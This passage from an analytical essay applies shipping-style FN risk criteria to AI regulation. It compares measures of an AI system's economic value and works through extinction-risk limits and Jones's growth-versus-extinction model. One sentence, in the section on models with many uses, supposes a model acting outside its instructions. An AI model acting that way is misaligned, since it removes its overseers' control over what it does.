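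Suppose a regulator has to choose among three designs for the 1,000-passenger ferry, whose intolerable limit is 0.05/N.

| Design | Accidents a year that kill 1 | Accidents a year that kill 10 | Accidents a year that kill 100 | Expected deaths a year | Largest ratio to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.07 | 1.2, at 100 deaths |
| B | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.8, at 100 deaths |
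| C | 0.06 | None | None | 0.06 | 1.2, at 1 death |

Only B passes, although it has the most expected deaths over 25 years, at 2.5 compared with 1.75 for A and 1.5 for C. This happens because the line sets a separate allowance for each accident size. B uses most of its allowance at all three sizes, while A and C exceed theirs at one size and leave most of the rest unused.

All three designs, however, are far below the safety budget used to derive the line, which for this ferry is 0.365 expected deaths a year, or ten times the airline benchmark. A cap on PLL at that level would pass all three and leave the regulator free to choose the one with the fewest expected deaths for its cost.

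The limit forces the worse choice only if nobody can improve A or C affordably. A's designers need to cut the frequency of its 100-death accidents by about a sixth, and they at least know from the line which accidents to work on. But if they can't do that at a reasonable price, a strict regulator has to reject the ship that would kill fewer people.

### Aversion to catastrophe

Defenders of FN limits can reply that B is better than A because it has fewer large disasters. An accident that kills 100 people may devastate one town, overwhelm its hospitals and destroy trust in ferries, so it may be worse than 100 separate deaths.

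If the badness of an accident is proportional to the number of people killed raised to some power, A and B are equal when that power is about 1.28. An accident that kills 100 people would then be as bad as about 360 separate deaths, and one that kills ten would be as bad as 19. Anyone less averse to large accidents than this should prefer A.

Spouge and Skjong cite surveys in which this aversion disappeared once researchers had separated out blame and lack of control. Those surveys give little support for such a large weight. Someone who objects to a ferry disaster because the owner was negligent has a good reason to want enforcement, but not to prefer 2.5 deaths over 1.75. The surveys are weaker evidence about accidents so large that a society could not recover from them, since few people have any experience to base an answer on.

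The FSA guidelines' example of hazard ranking treats large and small accidents alike if they have the same expected deaths per year. It adds a severity score, which is 3 plus the logarithm of the number of deaths, to a frequency score, which is 6 plus the logarithm of the yearly rate. An accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years scores 5 for severity and 3 for frequency. One that kills a single person every ten years scores 3 and 5. Both total 8, and both have 0.1 expected deaths a year. A team that ranked hazards this way and then applied an FN limit would weigh catastrophes differently in two parts of the same study.

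Aversion to catastrophe also can't explain why C fails. C has the fewest expected deaths and its accidents never kill more than one person, so giving more weight to large accidents can't make B better than C. Yet B passes and C fails. With a slope of −1, the test penalises any ship whose risk is concentrated at one accident size, even the smallest.

Evans and Verlander would replace the limit with a rule to minimise expected disutility, or average harm. The analyst multiplies each accident's frequency by a number for how bad it is and adds up the results. Someone averse to catastrophe can still give large accidents extra weight, but has to state the weight, so others can dispute it. For accidents too large to recover from, a separate ceiling like the one in Flanders limits the risk more directly than the slope of a line does.

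### Combining two activities

Evans and Verlander considered a different defect more serious: two systems can each be exactly at their limit without the pair being exactly at the combined limit. Evans and Høj show this with two systems that each have a limit of 1/N.

The first system has an accident every ten years that kills ten people, and the second has one every 100 years that kills 100. Each system reaches its own limit at one point. Their combined limit is 2/N, which allows 0.2 accidents a year that kill ten or more people. The actual frequency is 0.11 a year, or 55% of the limit. For accidents that kill 100 or more, the frequency is 50% of the limit. The pair therefore passes comfortably, although neither system has changed.

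The effect is large enough that two systems can each exceed their own limit and still pass when assessed together. If both systems had accidents 50% more often, each would be well over its own limit, but the pair would be at only 83% of the combined limit.

This qualifies the earlier argument that a proportional limit gives operators no reason to split or merge activities. An operator can still gain by merging activities with different accident patterns, because each can use allowance the other leaves unused. A limit on PLL avoids this problem, because the expected deaths of a merged activity are the sum of those of its parts.

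### A guideline or a rule

These defects support the 2015 advice from Spouge and colleagues to treat FN lines as guidelines. If the line is a rule, the regulator has to reject designs A and C. With a guideline, the regulator asks why they exceed the line, has the designers look for affordable improvements at that accident size, and can still approve the design with fewer expected deaths.

The danger is that a guideline will give way whenever following it becomes expensive, as the Dutch limit did at Schiphol. But having no firm criteria also causes problems. Skjong compared FSA with the European Commission's impact assessments and found that the Commission's guidelines lacked clear decision criteria, which led to inconsistencies between assessments and poor use of resources.

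A regulator can get most of that consistency by applying the same cost criterion to every measure. The limits on individual risk can also remain binding, since they protect particular people and don't depend on the shape of an FN curve. For the indexed line, the regulator could fix the procedure in advance instead of the outcome. Exceeding the line would trigger a review with a deadline, and anyone who wanted to approve the activity anyway would have to publish the reason and the expected number of deaths. The Dutch government could still have expanded Schiphol under this procedure, but it would have had to explain why the airport's benefits justified that much risk.

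### Signs that an indexed threshold is failing

A threshold that no activity ever exceeds, like the scrutiny line for British ports, may be too loose to have any effect. One way to check is to apply it to an activity that people later agreed was too dangerous, using the data available at the time. Bulk carriers would be a good test case. IACS credits FSA studies from the 2000s with helping to make them safer, and cites later reviews in which the risk fell as expected. Those reviews support the safety measures, but testing the scrutiny line would require calculating whether the ships' risk exceeded it before the measures came in.

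The absence of disasters is poor evidence that activities are within the threshold. Suppose 100 ferries are all exactly at the limit of 0.05/N. Together they would have an accident that kills 100 or more people about once in 20 years, so there is a 61% chance of going ten years without one. If the ferries were twice as dangerous as the limit allows, the chance would still be 37%. Ten years without such an accident would be surprising only if the risk were about ten times the limit, which would make the chance less than 1%. For rare accidents, judging whether a ship complies therefore depends almost entirely on the risk model.

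Germany and IACS therefore want teams to check their models against other information. They suggest a model should normally estimate a higher risk than accident records show, because people underreport accidents. They also warn against discarding catastrophes that have never happened just because their estimated frequency is low. If operators' models keep producing results slightly below the limit, a regulator should check whether the analysts adjusted their assumptions until the activity passed.

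Another bad sign is a value figure that comes from the firm whose limit depends on it. A ferry company that reports $75 million of revenue instead of $50 million gets a limit 50% looser. Using shipping's average income per passenger place avoids this, since an owner would have to misstate the size of the ship to get a looser limit. Where no such average exists, the regulator can insist on the figure in the firm's audited accounts, and should be suspicious if the firm claims a higher value when its limit is being set than it reports to investors or the tax office. The savings in a net cost calculation need the same scrutiny. Outside teams carry out FSA studies and an IMO group of experts reviews them, so someone other than the study's sponsor can at least question the figures.

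The regulator should also check whether the unit of assessment has changed. If a company fails the test as two ferry lines and passes after merging them on paper, the passengers are no safer. The regulator can require results for each ship as well as for the fleet. When the combined limit is the sum of the separate limits, the largest ratio of risk to limit for the merged lines can't exceed that of the worse line, so testing each part separately is at least as strict.

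Finally, the numbers may be out of date. An outdated benchmark rate and an outdated VPF would both have favoured shipowners over passengers. If a regulator had kept the airline death rate from the early 1990s and updated only the ferry's revenue, the acceptable number of deaths for 1,000 passenger places would have been 0.255 a year in 2015 instead of 0.0365. The old $3 million criterion would have ruled out the crew training and the bulkheads. Regulators can give each figure an expiry date and refuse approvals based on expired figures, so that firms that benefit from an old number have a reason to ask for a new one.

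## Estimating the economic value of an AI system

A regulator needs a yearly figure for V to apply a limit of q × V to an AI system. Shipping uses an average revenue per passenger place, which works because ferries sell much the same service from year to year. An AI developer's sales can double in a few months, many of its users pay nothing, and some of the benefit goes to people who never deal with the company. The regulator could measure revenue, consumer surplus, extra output or forecast growth, but these give very different values for the same system.

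### Developer revenue

Revenue is what customers pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026 in its stock market listing filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This figure covers sales already made. Many of the larger figures in the news are run rates, which project recent sales over a whole year, often by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve.

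| Company | Measure | Amount | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Booked revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | The company, in its filing |
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of September | About $71 billion | The company |
| Anthropic | Run rate, a month later | About $81 billion | The company |
| OpenAI | Booked revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person; OpenAI declined to comment |
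| OpenAI | Run rate, end of September | Close to $50 billion | The finance chief, in an interview |
| OpenAI | Run rate, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed people |

Anthropic's quarterly figure comes from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and its run rates come from *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* (NDTV Profit). OpenAI's booked revenue comes from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and both its run rates come from *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

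The choice between booked revenue and run rate can double the answer. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May, as Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, notes. With growth that fast, a year's booked revenue mostly describes a much smaller company. Anthropic booked about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, half of its run rate at the end of that period. (The twelve-month figure relies partly on a leaked total for 2025.)

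Companies also disagree about what to include in revenue. OpenAI had indicated to investors that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, then told them it was almost $50 billion. An unnamed source in The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, and pays those partners about 16% of each dollar. OpenAI leaves such sales out. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the difference instead to investors taking $40 billion as the August figure and adding 70% growth. A regulator can prevent inconsistent accounting by writing its own definition of revenue, and prevent this kind of extrapolation by ignoring run rates.

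Even a well-defined revenue figure overstates what a developer contributes. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. That $5.6 billion is other companies' revenue, and subtracting it leaves about $6 billion.

Revenue can also move a threshold in the wrong direction. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's sales by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers were getting the same service for less, but a revenue-indexed threshold would have tightened. Misuse would have loosened it by adding revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion on nine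 months' sales. A regulator should exclude this revenue, though the developer may not identify it until well after the regulator has set the limit.

If a regulator values an AI company at what investors would pay, its asset value is no more stable than its revenue, although Spouge and Skjong preferred asset value for its stability. In October 2026, news reports said Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The share prices it proposed in November implied at most about $1.02 trillion, and the research firm New Constructs had earlier valued it at $150 billion. All of these figures also include profits that investors expect from models that don't exist yet.

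### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 a month gets $30 of surplus each month. A user of a free chatbot who would have paid $10 gets $10 of surplus but adds nothing to subscription revenue.

Researchers can't observe the most a person would pay for a service, so they ask people to choose between keeping it and giving it up for money. The smallest payment a person would take is their "willingness to accept". Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of American adults about losing all AI chatbots for a month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that willingness to accept equals the surplus at the market price because people who give up a service also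 stop paying for it, and they account for that saving when they answer.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment for a month without chatbots | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

*What is Generative AI Worth?* calculates the totals by multiplying the average payment by the number of users and by twelve months. The average is the right figure for a total, but in 2026 it is eleven times the median, so a minority of users with very high valuations account for most of the surplus.

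Collis has published the answers behind the $98 average. About 51% of users would refuse $3 to give up the tools for a month, 28% would refuse $150, and 12% would refuse $400. If refusals fall steadily between the amounts offered and valuations are capped at $400, the average is about $98. But half of that comes from the gap between $150 and $400, where the researchers offered no amounts. The average would be about $79 if everyone who would refuse $150 but accept $400 valued the tools at just above $150, and $117 if they all valued them at just below $400. It would be higher still if some of the 12% valued the tools at thousands of dollars.

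The surveys cover personal use in one country, so they miss most of the benefit to businesses and all of the benefit to people in other countries. They also leave out harm to third parties. The researchers asked about losing every chatbot at once, which is a larger problem for a regulator judging one system. A person who would have to be paid $124.50 to give up Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together might accept $5 to give up one of them, because the other two would do nearly as well. Adding up the $5 answers would give far less than the value of all chatbots, while crediting each developer with $124.50 per user would count the same benefit three times.

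Switching from revenue to surplus can also loosen a limit without anyone noticing. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion in the United States from generative AI. If the regulator measured AI's value by surplus instead of revenue but kept a benchmark of airline deaths per dollar of airline revenue, the permitted risk would rise about fourteenfold. Airline passengers get consumer surplus too, so the benchmark has to include theirs.

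### Output and productivity

Businesses buy AI to produce more, or to produce the same for less, and a regulator could try to value the additional output. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a US Senate committee that studies now cover customer support, programming, legal analysis, writing and education. The results depend heavily on which stage of production researchers measure.

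Programming is the clearest example of AI tools increasing the amount of work done by more than the amount of finished output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on their use of AI tools. It compared the number of commits (saved changes to code) made by developers who adopted a tool with the number made by similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

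They attribute the gap to the human work still needed between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weight on AI coding and human work, 2.8 times as much coding raises output by about 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%, because somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

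Suppose firms produced $100 billion of software a year before adopting an AI model. The model adds $180 billion a year if value rises in proportion to commits, $30 billion if it rises with releases, and nothing if it rises with total usage. Commits are the weakest measure, since nobody benefits from code that never reaches a user. Flat usage doesn't show that the gain was zero, because people may be spending the same time on better apps.

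A regulator could also check whether AI has raised the profits of the firms that use it. Profit is an imperfect test, because competition can force firms to pass the benefit on to buyers as lower prices. But a developer that claims its model has transformed its customers' output should be able to point to some whose results improved.

### Forecast growth

A regulator who expects AI's main benefits to arrive later could use an economy-wide forecast. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that current models are meant to perform. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts him with Brynjolfsson, who sees potential for massive productivity gains.

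Stanford economist Charles Jones has explored a much higher case than either describes. He models one of the most optimistic forecasts, growth of 10% a year, which would raise incomes more than fiftyfold in 40 years. Gilson (2024) points out in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* that American income per person only doubled over the last 40 years, which is growth of about 1.75% a year.

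If the low view means an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year and the high view an extra 8 points, AI would add about $117 billion to a $117 trillion world economy in the first year on the low view and $9.4 trillion on the high one. The 0.1-point figure is invented, but any reasonable choice leaves a very wide gap.

Income also leaves out health. Gilson describes a second version of Jones's model in which AI halves mortality, and the extinction risk people would accept rises from 4% to 25% or more. Jones says none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

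Events since 2024 don't settle whether the high or the low view is right. People adopted AI quickly. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI tools by late 2024. Revenue and consumer surplus have both grown fast since then, which fits the high view, but the evidence on released software fits the low view better. Even the latest revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to only about 0.1% of the world economy, so two years of rapid sales growth are compatible with either forecast.

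A forecast of economic growth from AI is a poor basis for setting one system's risk limit. If five developers each claimed credit for all of that growth, their combined risk allowance would be five times too large. There is no agreed way to divide the growth among developers, or between AI and the people who learn to use it.

### One model with many uses

An AI model can earn most of its revenue from one use and create most of its risk through another, unlike a ferry, whose revenue and risk come from the same crossings. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year from programming and $10 million from helping laboratories design experiments, and that nearly all of its catastrophic risk comes from the laboratory work. If the regulator indexes the risk limit to the model's total revenue, the laboratory service gets about a thousand times the allowance it would get based on its own revenue.

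The developer can partly avoid this problem by offering the uses separately. In November 2026, Anthropic released two variants of one model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and restricted Mythos to vetted organisations through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. A regulator could set a separate limit for each variant based only on that variant's revenue. Separate limits work less well for risks that come with every use, such as a model acting outside its instructions, because no single group of customers accounts for them.

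### Forecasts before release and the developer's interest

A regulator has to set the limit before release, when the system has earned nothing. Developers' forecasts are unreliable even over a few months. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's run rate was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to unnamed people in the Hindustan Times article. They largely blamed a weak response to its new model, GPT-6.2. Underestimates could be much larger. A forecast that Anthropic's run rate would double in the first five months of 2026 would have been too low by more than half.

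Overestimating a system's value is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the public will already have borne the additional risk by the time the sales figures come in. The regulator could start from the low end of the forecast and raise the risk limit as sales data arrives. This would cost the developer some money if the model succeeded, but only for the first few months.

The developer has most of the data on sales and use, and would gain from a high estimate. Comparing a company's claims with what it reports to investors is a useful check on a ferry company, but a weaker one here because a developer selling shares also wants to look valuable to investors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus put its market opportunity at $40 trillion, the value that knowledge workers created worldwide in 2025. That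 is about 1,200 times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A developer could easily offer a regulator the same kind of figure as an estimate of future benefits, although nobody presented the $40 trillion as the value of Claude.

Audited revenue is much harder to inflate than estimates of surplus or productivity. For those estimates, the regulator could pay for its own surveys and require developers to give independent researchers access to usage data. Demirer and colleagues needed such data to show how much of the rise in coding did not carry through to released software. A developer that published only the rise in commits would have made its tools look far better.

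### Revenue taken from other firms

Some of a new model's revenue would have gone to another company. If a bank replaces a $1 million OpenAI contract with an Anthropic contract at the same price, Anthropic's revenue rises by $1 million, but the bank gains only the difference in quality between the two services. OpenAI's advertising business, which recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, presumably gets some of that from companies that would otherwise have advertised elsewhere. There are signs in the app marketplaces that this happens among AI's customers too. If new apps appear but total usage doesn't rise, some of the new apps are probably drawing users from older ones.

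When a limit covers the whole industry, customers switching between developers doesn't change total revenue, because one company's gain is another's loss. Switching matters when the regulator judges a single model and its rivals' limits don't fall correspondingly. Airline and ferry revenue also includes some business taken from competitors, so a regulator who subtracts such business from AI revenue should try to subtract it from the benchmark too.

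### The value of this model over the last one

When a developer asks to release a new model, the old one is usually still available. The regulator is then deciding whether people should have the new model as well, so the relevant value is its improvement over the old one.

Suppose a developer wants to release model B, which would earn $20 billion in its first year. Without B, the developer would earn $14 billion that year from its current model, A, so B adds $6 billion. If $4 billion of this would come from customers leaving rival developers, only $2 billion is new spending. The customers who switch presumably get something better, so $2 billion is a low estimate of the benefit.

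The choice is often between releasing B now and releasing it later. If three more months of testing would make B safer, waiting costs three months of the improvement, or $0.5 billion if the $2 billion is spread evenly over the year. The $20 billion is irrelevant to this decision because the developer would earn $14 billion of it anyway and most of the rest after the delay.

Delay costs more if it also holds up every later model. If B's successors all arrived three months late and each brought a similar improvement, society would lose $0.5 billion every year, or $5 billion over ten years. That depends on whether the developer's researchers can continue with the next model while others finish testing B.

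OpenAI's recent releases suggest that a new model can add little revenue over the one it replaces. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards, and customers kept using GPT-6. After it released GPT-6.2, its revenue run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier. Valuing the new model by total revenue could give a figure of tens of billions of dollars a year, even though sales had barely changed. Without the new model, however, sales might have fallen if customers had left for Anthropic.

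The risk estimate has to use the same baseline as the value estimate. A developer who counted B's full $20 billion value, but only the risk B adds beyond A's, would be using A's benefits to justify B's additional risk. If the regulator counts only B's $6 billion improvement over A, it should compare that improvement with the additional risk.

### The range for one system

The table gives first-year values for model B, assuming that computing costs are about half of revenue, as they were at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, and that the run rate at the end of the year is twice the year's revenue. Consumer surplus is calculated assuming that B has a quarter of the 115 million American users, each with a surplus of $124.50 a month.

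| Measure | Value of model B |
|---|---|
| Booked revenue plus consumer surplus | $63 billion |
| Run rate at the end of the year | $40 billion |
| Booked revenue | $20 billion |
| Booked revenue less computing costs | $10 billion |
| Additional revenue compared with keeping model A | $6 billion |
| Additional revenue, excluding sales taken from rivals | $2 billion |
| The same, for release now instead of in three months | $0.5 billion |

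A developer could reasonably defend any of these estimates. The first includes the benefit to people who pay little or nothing, although it credits B with the whole value of having a chatbot. The last is the most relevant if the regulator is deciding whether to require three more months of testing. The table leaves out growth forecasts and the $40 trillion market, which would make the range much wider but don't measure what one model contributes. Even without them, the highest figure is 126 times the lowest, and a risk limit proportional to value would vary by the same factor.

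## Calculating an indexed threshold for AI

For the worst AI accidents, the regulator's choice of value measure hardly matters. Putting a leading AI company's revenue into the shipping formula limits the risk of human extinction to about 2 in a billion a year. Many AI researchers' estimates of that risk are hundreds of thousands of times higher. The economist Charles Jones instead weighs extinction risk against faster growth. In his model, society could accept a one-off risk of about 2% to 35% in return for growth of 10% a year, depending on how quickly extra income loses its value to people.

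### The shipping formula with an AI company's revenue

The AI limits here are example calculations, not published figures. Anthropic had a revenue run rate of $47 billion in late May 2026. At DNV GL's rate of 0.73 deaths per billion dollars of airline revenue, the acceptable average would be about 34 deaths a year.

The worst AI accident could kill everyone, so the line has to run up to 8 billion deaths, whereas a ferry's stops at the number of people the ship carries. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8,000,000,000 is about 23.4, and dividing 34.3 by 23.4 gives an F(1) of about 1.5 a year. Multiplying and dividing by the usual factor of ten gives an intolerable limit of 15/N and a negligible limit of 0.15/N.

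| People killed | Intolerable if more frequent than | Negligible if less frequent than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Once in 7 years | Once in 680 years |
| 10,000 or more | Once in 680 years | Once in 68,000 years |
| 1 million or more | Once in 68,000 years | Once in 6.8 million years |
| Everyone | Once in 545 million years | Once in 55 billion years |

The intolerable limit is a yearly probability of about 1.5 in 100,000 for a million deaths and 2 in a billion for extinction. At this limit, the company may cause 343 expected deaths a year from accidents of all sizes, and a slope of −1 leaves about 15 of those for extinction. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so it averages 15 deaths a year at a yearly probability of about 2 in a billion.

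The line is far looser for small accidents. Every seven years, one company could have an accident that kills 100 or more people and stay within the limit. The public would probably not tolerate that from a chatbot maker, even though the allowance per dollar is the same as for a ferry.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. The $0.5 billion value is the lowest estimate for the invented model B. The $117 trillion value is world output, a deliberately extreme choice that attributes everything the economy produces to AI.

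| Change | Limit for a million or more deaths | Limit for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 68,000 years | Once in 545 million years |
| Airline death rate from the early 1990s (q = 5.1) | Once in 9,800 years | Once in 78 million years |
| Value of $0.5 billion | Once in 6.4 million years | Once in 51 billion years |
| Value of $117 trillion | Once in 27 years | Once in 219,000 years |
| Slope of −2 | Once in 4.8 billion years | Once in 300 million billion years |
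| Whole allowance given to extinction | Once in 23 million years | Once in 23 million years |

The slope matters most. Changing it from −1 to −2 makes the extinction limit about 560 million times stricter, even though the slope doesn't depend on AI's economic value. Changing the slope can loosen the limit far less, since the limit would be only 23 times higher even if the regulator gave extinction the whole allowance and permitted no other accidents. The benchmark rate matters least, differing by a factor of seven between the early 1990s and 2012.

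The second factor is the value assigned to AI. Raising it from $0.5 billion to world output raises the extinction limit by a factor of 234,000, to about 5 in a million a year. Using world output would also permit 850,000 expected deaths a year from accidents of all sizes, an average annual risk of about 1 in 9,400 for every person alive. At about this point, HSE's limit on individual risk to the public would become the binding one.

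Even at this extreme value, many AI researchers' estimates of the risk would exceed the limit. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that found a median estimate of 5% or 10% for existential risk from AI, depending on the question. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 270,000 times the limit based on Anthropic's revenue and 110 times the limit based on world output. The comparison is rough because existential risk can also include permanent disasters that people survive. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a trillion a year would find AI acceptable at any of these values. The choice of value measure changes the result only for estimates in between.

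### Where the comparison with airlines breaks down

A benchmark based on airline passengers may be too lenient for AI, because passengers choose to fly and benefit from the trip, while an AI accident could kill people who have never used the product. Shipping's limit on individual risk is ten times stricter for people ashore than for crew, and a similar adjustment would cut the extinction limit to 2 in 10 billion a year. But at $47 billion, the average person's risk from all permitted accidents is only about 1 in 23 million a year, far below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. The objection is stronger for an AI system that endangers a small group, such as the neighbours of a plant it controls, because each of them could face a much higher risk even if the total risk were the same.

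A more serious problem is that nobody could show that an AI system meets the limit. The formula extends a death rate from plane crashes, which kill a few hundred people at most, to an event more than ten million times larger. Aviation also has limits of around one in a billion, but they apply per flight-hour. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year passes a billion hours in 20 years, which gives engineers some evidence about whether their estimates were right. The AI limit applies per year, and there is only one world to observe. If the true extinction risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, more than half a million times the limit, there would still be a 90% chance of a century without extinction.

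The formula also assumes that the activity continues after an accident. When a ferry sinks, the other ferries keep earning revenue and the regulator can change the rules. Extinction would end the revenue meant to justify the risk, along with every other source of value to people. The formula counts extinction as 8 billion deaths, the same as 8 billion accidents that each kill one person over many centuries, and leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Jones's 2025 paper includes one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the value of survival. On that basis, the extinction limit should be three times stricter, and counting more generations would tighten it further.

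Finally, if each AI developer had its own allowance, the risks would add up, because all the developers would endanger the same 8 billion people. With a hundred developers, each person's risk would be the sum of a hundred allowances. Ferries differ because each carries its own passengers, so adding one doesn't make people on the others less safe. To limit the total risk from AI, a regulator would need to set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers.

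Competition makes that harder. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's rational choice leaves all of them worse off. Each company reasons that slowing down alone won't stop the others, and that it may be safer than they are, so it keeps racing. An allowance indexed to each company's revenue would strengthen the incentive to race, because a developer that won customers by releasing early would also be allowed to take more risk.

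### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of extinction a society would accept in return for much faster economic growth if it wanted to maximise people's total wellbeing. This approach indexes acceptable risk to value without using another industry's accident record.

He needs a utility function, a formula that gives a year of life a score based on how much a person consumes that year. Death scores zero. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is about $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six years of consumption. If today's average consumption is c = 1, two of his functions are:

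log utility: u(c) = 6 + ln(c)

utility with a curvature of 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Curvature, written γ, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Log utility has a curvature of 1. Log utility and a function with a curvature of 2 both give today's average person a score of 6. If that person became 55 times richer, the score would rise to 10 under log utility but only to 6.98 with a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 2, the score would stay below 7 however rich the person became.

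In the first version of the model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year adds 10% of a year's consumption but brings an expected loss of 1% of the value of a year of life. Jones treats both the gain and the loss as lasting forever, so the number of years cancels out. The AI is therefore worth running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

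Under log utility, the value of a year of life rises from six to ten years of consumption only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years of growth, over which the total extinction risk is 33%. With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. Society then stops the AI after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI is worth running only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society never turns the AI on, even under log utility. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

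The second version has a single risk of extinction at the start. If people survive, growth is 10% a year forever instead of 2%. The table shows the value of the future per person, in years of today's consumption. Jones gives the percentages, and the other figures come from putting his numbers into his formula.

| Curvature | Future without AI | Future with AI, if people survive | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if consumption becomes infinite at once |
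|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 350 | 538 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 325 | 342 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 317 | 323 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With a curvature of 2, AI raises the value of the future from 325 to 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 342 exceeds 325, so the risk must be below 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350. Under log utility, infinite consumption has infinite value, so people would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a curvature above 1.

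The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. In the first version of the model, the poorer person would run an AI with a 2% yearly risk, while the richer one would refuse even a 1% risk. Jones's figures are for Americans, so an average person in a poor country, who would probably have little say in the decision, should be more willing to accept risk than his results suggest.

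### What longer lives change

If AI cured diseases, people could live longer as well as consume more. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With growth of 10%, this raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% if the curvature is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if it is 3. Each extra year of life counts in full, while extra consumption adds less and less value. The gain from longer lives is also in the same units as the loss from extinction, since both are measured in years of life.

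Caring more about the future can make people accept more risk if lives also get longer. In the version with infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, Jones lowers the rate at which society discounts future wellbeing. The highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, because extinction destroys a more valuable future, but rises from about 30% to 91% with them, because every later generation lives longer too.

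Part of the increase comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster, and his model counts every additional person as a benefit. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post replying to the paper, tests several ways of valuing population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the highest acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 52%, depending on the method. The 8% comes from a function in which each additional person counts for less as the population grows. A regulator using this model would therefore have to decide how to value additional people, a disputed question in population ethics, before setting a limit.

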